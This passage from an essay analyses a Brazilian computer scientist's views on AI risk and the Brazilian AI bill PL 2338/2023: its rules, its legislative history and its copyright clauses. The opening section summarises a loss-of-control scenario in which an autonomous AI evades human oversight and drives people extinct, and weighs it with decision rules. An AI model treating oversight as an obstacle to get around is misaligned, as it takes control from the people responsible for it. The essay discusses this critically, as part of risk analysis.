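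### The case for putting loss of control first

People who give priority to loss of control would say that Cozman's interviews leave out the biggest danger. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, briefly gives their argument. It describes an artificial general intelligence that acts on its own and plans better than any human. If its goals were not fully aligned with ours, it might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it. It might then alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, and people could die out because it was indifferent to their survival, without any malice or ordinary malfunction.

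*Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that this should come before harms that we can already see. The paper, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of "AI doomsday", appeals to the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

In an invented example, a precaution causes a loss of 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000. It is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% chance reduces the expected loss by 1. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance is between 0 and 5%. The upper figure is not outlandish, since Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction. At 5%, the expected loss is 50 without the precaution and 26 with it.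 The precaution therefore has the better worst case, and choosing on that basis is one of the decision rules that Mauá and Cozman review in their work on credal networks.

So Cozman's own research gives a reason, though not a conclusive one, to take the scenario seriously. The more permissive rule he and Mauá discuss would accept both options here. The worst-case rule also has a well-known weakness, which is that anyone can invent a catastrophe and claim that its probability might be 5%. We need some reason to think the upper figure isn't just made up.

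Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will be an agent or remain a tool. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who review the assumptions behind existential-risk scenarios, note that these scenarios treat AI as a potentially autonomous agent that could seize control of infrastructure or even of humanity. Cozman calls it a tool. A tool doesn't resist being switched off, but it can be inaccurate or people can misuse it, and those are the sorts of risk he names.

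In 2023 it was fairly reasonable to think of AI mainly as a tool, but it is less so now that companies build systems to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Cozman's doubts about whether language models could reason well were also somewhat reassuring, because a system that reasons badly is unlikely to outwit its operators, but later results have weakened those doubts. Someone who in 2023 set aside the risk of losing control of AI because the systems were too limited should reconsider it, though these developments don't show that loss of control is likely.

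Many AI researchers share Cozman's priorities, however. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 of them and reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threat was not their main concern. They often worried about misuse, though few gave specific examples. Brazil also has a practical reason to start with present harms. A Brazilian hospital can require doctors to check every diagnosis now, while the systems most likely to escape human control would probably come from companies abroad.

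Brazilian researchers can still help to assess that danger. André de Carvalho, the USP computer scientist whose history of Brazilian AI Cozman used in his talk, was one of 100 experts from 30 countries who worked on the International AI Safety Report, according to Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025). The report, which the British government released in January 2025, examines loss of control among other risks.

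## His case against premature regulation and the Brazilian AI bill

Cozman has urged caution about regulating AI since at least November 2023. Throughout that time, Congress has been considering PL 2338/2023, which would be Brazil's first general AI law. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but two years later the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has apparently not voted on it.

### What the bill would do

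PL 2338/2023 takes a risk-based approach to regulation, imposing more duties on more dangerous uses of AI. A language model would face few rules when used to recommend films and many when used to rank job applicants. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* describes the bill as heavily inspired by the European Union's AI Act, which works in much the same way.

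The Senate's text bans uses with "excessive risk", including manipulating people in ways that harm them, predicting from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime, and weapons that select and attack targets on their own. It also bans real-time facial recognition in public places, with broad exceptions such as searches for missing people and fugitives. "High-risk" uses stay legal under strict conditions. These include hiring, school admissions, access to essential services, help with medical diagnosis and self-driving vehicles. Most other uses face only light duties.

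Everyone affected by an AI system would have a right to know they are dealing with one and a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation of its decision, challenge the decision and ask for human review.

The duties apply to the developers of a system and to the businesses and public bodies that use it. For high-risk systems, they have to keep records, test for accuracy and bias, make human oversight possible and assess the likely effects on people's rights. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation. A group reaches that cap at R$2.5 billion in revenue, so the maximum fine would be a smaller share of revenue for a company as large as Google than for a medium-sized Brazilian company.

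ANPD, the data protection authority, would coordinate a supervisory system called the SIA. Existing regulators such as the central bank would belong to it and keep supervising their own sectors.

The bill deals with most of the dangers Cozman listed in his 2023 radio interview. A program that gave medical opinions would often count as high-risk, and one that made decisions without telling anyone would violate the right to information. The bill does much less about excessive automation. It has some general provisions to protect workers, but it doesn't limit how many jobs a company may automate.

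### Three and a half years in Congress

In 2021 the Chamber passed an earlier AI bill, PL 21/2020, which consisted mostly of general principles. The Senate asked a commission of jurists to draft something more substantial. They finished in December 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced their draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. That August, at Pacheco's request, the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine the draft and related bills, according to the report by Senator Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur (the member who recommends what to do with a bill and usually rewrites it). The final text included parts of seven other bills, among them PL 21/2020, according to Correio Braziliense (2025).

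Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da Inteligência Artificial* (2024). One dispute was about passages requiring AI systems to respect the "integrity of information" and combat disinformation. Brasil de Fato reports that the government and the opposition made a deal, Gomes withdrew some passages, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024 in a symbolic vote, which does not record individual votes. The full Senate passed it five days later. The bill reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the Senate vote, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

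The Chamber created a special committee with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Its first topic was how to define and regulate AI, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025). The research organization Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September.

The bill then stalled. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro's report was unfinished, other business was blocking the agenda, and he wanted to talk to the Senate first. The Senate's agreement matters because it has to consider any changes the Chamber makes. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until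 after the October elections.

The Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), and there was no sign of a vote by early December.

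The Senate's version therefore seems to be the latest that either house has approved, but two parts of it may change. The government has sent Congress a companion bill to create the SIA, according to Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), probably because the constitution allows only the president to propose laws that give new tasks to federal agencies. Deputies have also discussed removing some or all of the section on copyright.

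### What Cozman has said about regulation

Cozman's main published statement on regulation is a short article on AI and Brazilian democracy that he wrote with the law professor Cristina Godoy de Oliveira and the political scientist João Paulo Candia Veiga. In its summary, the three ask for a more balanced debate about AI and fake news and warn against preemptive regulation, meaning regulation adopted before a technology's harms and uses are well understood. They thank IBM for its support and declare no competing interests.

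The article appeared on 20 November 2023, when the main text before the Senate was still Pacheco's original, so it could not have assessed the version the Senate passed more than a year later. That version may have met part of the concern about fake news, because the December 2024 deal was about the passages on disinformation.

Cozman's remarks from the period suggest two reasons for caution about regulation, although he doesn't develop either at length. First, in the week the article came out, he described the dangers to privacy and medicine as not yet known, and it is hard to write a precise rule against an unknown danger. Second, he complained in 2024 that Brazil talked a lot about how to regulate AI and little about how to develop it. His slides recommend "training, training" and "investment, investment".

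Cozman does not oppose regulation itself. In the same slides, he concludes that it should be "measured and intelligent", which is compatible with a fairly demanding law. In May 2025, five months after the Senate vote, he advised Congress to discuss the matter calmly. That advice concerns timing, and we can't tell from it whether he would accept the Senate's list of high-risk uses, the right to human review or the fines.

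### When it makes sense to wait

Whether caution is right depends largely on how much a country learns by waiting and how easily it can correct a bad law. Suppose, for example, that a law has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good a year and a 50% chance of doing 6 units of damage a year by blocking useful products. Its expected benefit is 2 units a year. Suppose also that after one year everyone will know which case is true.

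If Congress passes the law now and can never change it, the expected benefit over five years is 10 units. If Congress waits a year and passes the law only if it turns out to be useful, the expected benefit is zero in the first year and 5 units in each of the next four, or 20 in total, so waiting is much better. But if Congress can pass the law now and repeal it after a year, the expected benefit is 2 units in the first year and the same 20 afterwards. Acting early is then slightly better than waiting, even though nobody knows at the start whether the law is useful.

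Brazil's experience gives some support to each side. The jurists finished their draft within days of ChatGPT's release, and it had no specific rules for generative AI. The Senate added some later, which was easier than amending a law already in force. Congress has taken more than three years over the bill, and it may also take years to fix a flawed law. Another argument for patience is that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

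On the other hand, the Senate's text lets the supervisory system add new uses to the high-risk list, so at least some corrections wouldn't need a new law. A country that waits three years to legislate may also learn little in that time, because companies have little reason to publish their systems' mistakes unless a law makes them keep records and assess the effects.

The word "preemptive" is also less accurate than it was in 2023. Congress has since held the calm discussion that Cozman asked for, though electoral politics and a crowded agenda caused much of the delay.

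### The case for acting now

In July 2025, while the Chamber was holding its hearings, Bruno Bioni, Laura Schertel Mendes and Virgílio Almeida rejected the claim that regulation kills innovation. Bioni and Mendes had both sat on the commission of jurists, so they were partly defending their own work. All three are right that the claim is too sweeping. A hospital may be more willing to buy a diagnostic program if somebody has had to test it, and a developer that tests carefully no longer has to compete with one that doesn't. But some rules do more harm than good, so the general point can't settle whether this bill is good. It also doesn't really answer Cozman, who asked for measured regulation and did not claim that all regulation is harmful.

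Glauco Arbix, the sociologist who works at C4AI, holds that governments have a duty to set limits on AI. This challenges Cozman's lack of urgency more directly. If the state has a duty to protect people from harmful systems, its uncertainty about future systems is a poor reason to leave people exposed to the ones already in use. Cozman could accept the duty and reply that a badly written limit doesn't protect anyone. They would then disagree about whether Brazil already knows enough about some of the harms to write good rules against them.

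C4AI's own research suggests that at least one kind of AI harm is more than hypothetical. Researchers at the center studied about 2,300 lawsuits over loans approved by facial recognition. When a lender relies on a picture of a face to confirm who is borrowing, a mistake or fraud can leave someone with a debt they never agreed to. The lawsuits are only allegations, and counting them doesn't give an error rate, since the count leaves out loans that went smoothly.

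The lawsuits also show that Brazilians can already go to court. Consumer law covers many disputes with lenders, and the data protection law lets people ask for a review of decisions a machine made alone. This supports Cozman's view that there is no emergency. But the right to a review is weak, because since 2019 the law has not guaranteed that a human will do it. The AI bill would add that guarantee for high-risk systems.

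It is uncertain whether the bill would help these borrowers. The Senate's high-risk list excludes biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm a particular person's identity, and a lender could argue that its system does only this. The study is therefore better evidence that AI is already causing disputes than that the bill would resolve them.

A narrower law might deal with such cases sooner. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI. The bill includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Such a law fits the idea of measured regulation quite well because it starts from complaints people already have. It would not create the bans or the supervisory system in PL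 2338/2023.

Elections are the other area that Brazil regulated without waiting for a general AI law. In 2024, the Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaigns and required campaigns to label AI-generated material. Startupi described the court's demands for 2026 as immediate and severe. These rules covered the danger to democracy that Oliveira and colleagues had written about.

They didn't settle every case. Before the 2026 election, Brazilians argued over Dona Maria, an AI-generated character whose creator denied having made her for electoral purposes. Tech Policy Press quotes one observer who blamed the confusion on the lack of a specific AI law. A general law might well have made it clearer who had to label such a video. But somebody would still have had to decide whether the character was campaigning or just expressing an opinion, and a rule that made such videos too easy to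 punish would threaten free speech. The 2023 call for balance looks sensible here.

### Industry's objections and the copyright dispute

The National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Brasil de Fato reported shortly before the Senate committee's vote. Critics in the business press have since argued that the bill could undermine the legal predictability it promises. The objection has some force, because companies would answer both to ANPD and to the regulator of their own sector, and many of the details would come only in later regulations. This would be hardest for small companies, which can't spread the cost of legal advice over millions of customers.

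The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), acknowledges in its study of the bill that the lack of specific rules also creates legal uncertainty for companies. A company that expects rules but doesn't know what they will be may put off an investment it would have made under either a strict law or a lenient one. A long, calm debate therefore has a drawback even for people who dislike regulation.

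The bill would probably affect research less than business. The Senate's text exempts research, testing and development as long as nobody puts the system on the market, so most of C4AI's work would fall outside the main duties. Congress can also pass the bill alongside measures to develop AI, though a crowded agenda makes that harder. Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that in June 2026 Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritize a bill that encourages investment in data centers, but ruled out adding those incentives to PL 2338/2023.

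The bill's copyright section is the part that could most plausibly hold back Brazilian AI. Silvia Gandelman (2026), who chairs the copyright committee of the Brazilian lawyers' institute, reproduces the Senate's version in *Indicação 76/2026* and warns that removing it would endanger authors' rights. Under this section, developers have to publish a summary of the protected works they used. Authors can forbid the use of their work, except for research, and companies have to pay for what they use. The parties can negotiate the price, which must take into account the size of the company and how much its system competes with the original works.

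Payment is due only to rights holders who live in Brazil or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. If the United States doesn't offer such protection, a company would have to pay for a Brazilian newspaper's articles but not for an American newspaper's. Portuguese text would then cost more than English text, and a company might respond by using less of it. One of Cozman's main complaints is that language technology already neglects Portuguese.

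The case for payment is still serious. A chatbot that summarizes the news can take readers away from the newspapers that paid for the reporting, and if those newspapers close, there will be less good Portuguese text to train on. *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (Senado Notícias, 2026) covers an August 2026 debate in which experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation. A lower price for small developers might partly achieve this, and the bill's reference to company size would allow it.

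The exception for research also needs clearer wording. It lets universities, libraries and museums mine protected works if they have lawful access, have no commercial purpose and use no more than they need. But it excludes any institution "linked" to a for-profit company that supplies AI systems. C4AI belongs to a public university, but a court might decide that IBM's role in funding and running it counts as a link. The Carolina corpus should be safe because its texts already have free licenses, but a later project that used books or newspapers without such licenses might not be.
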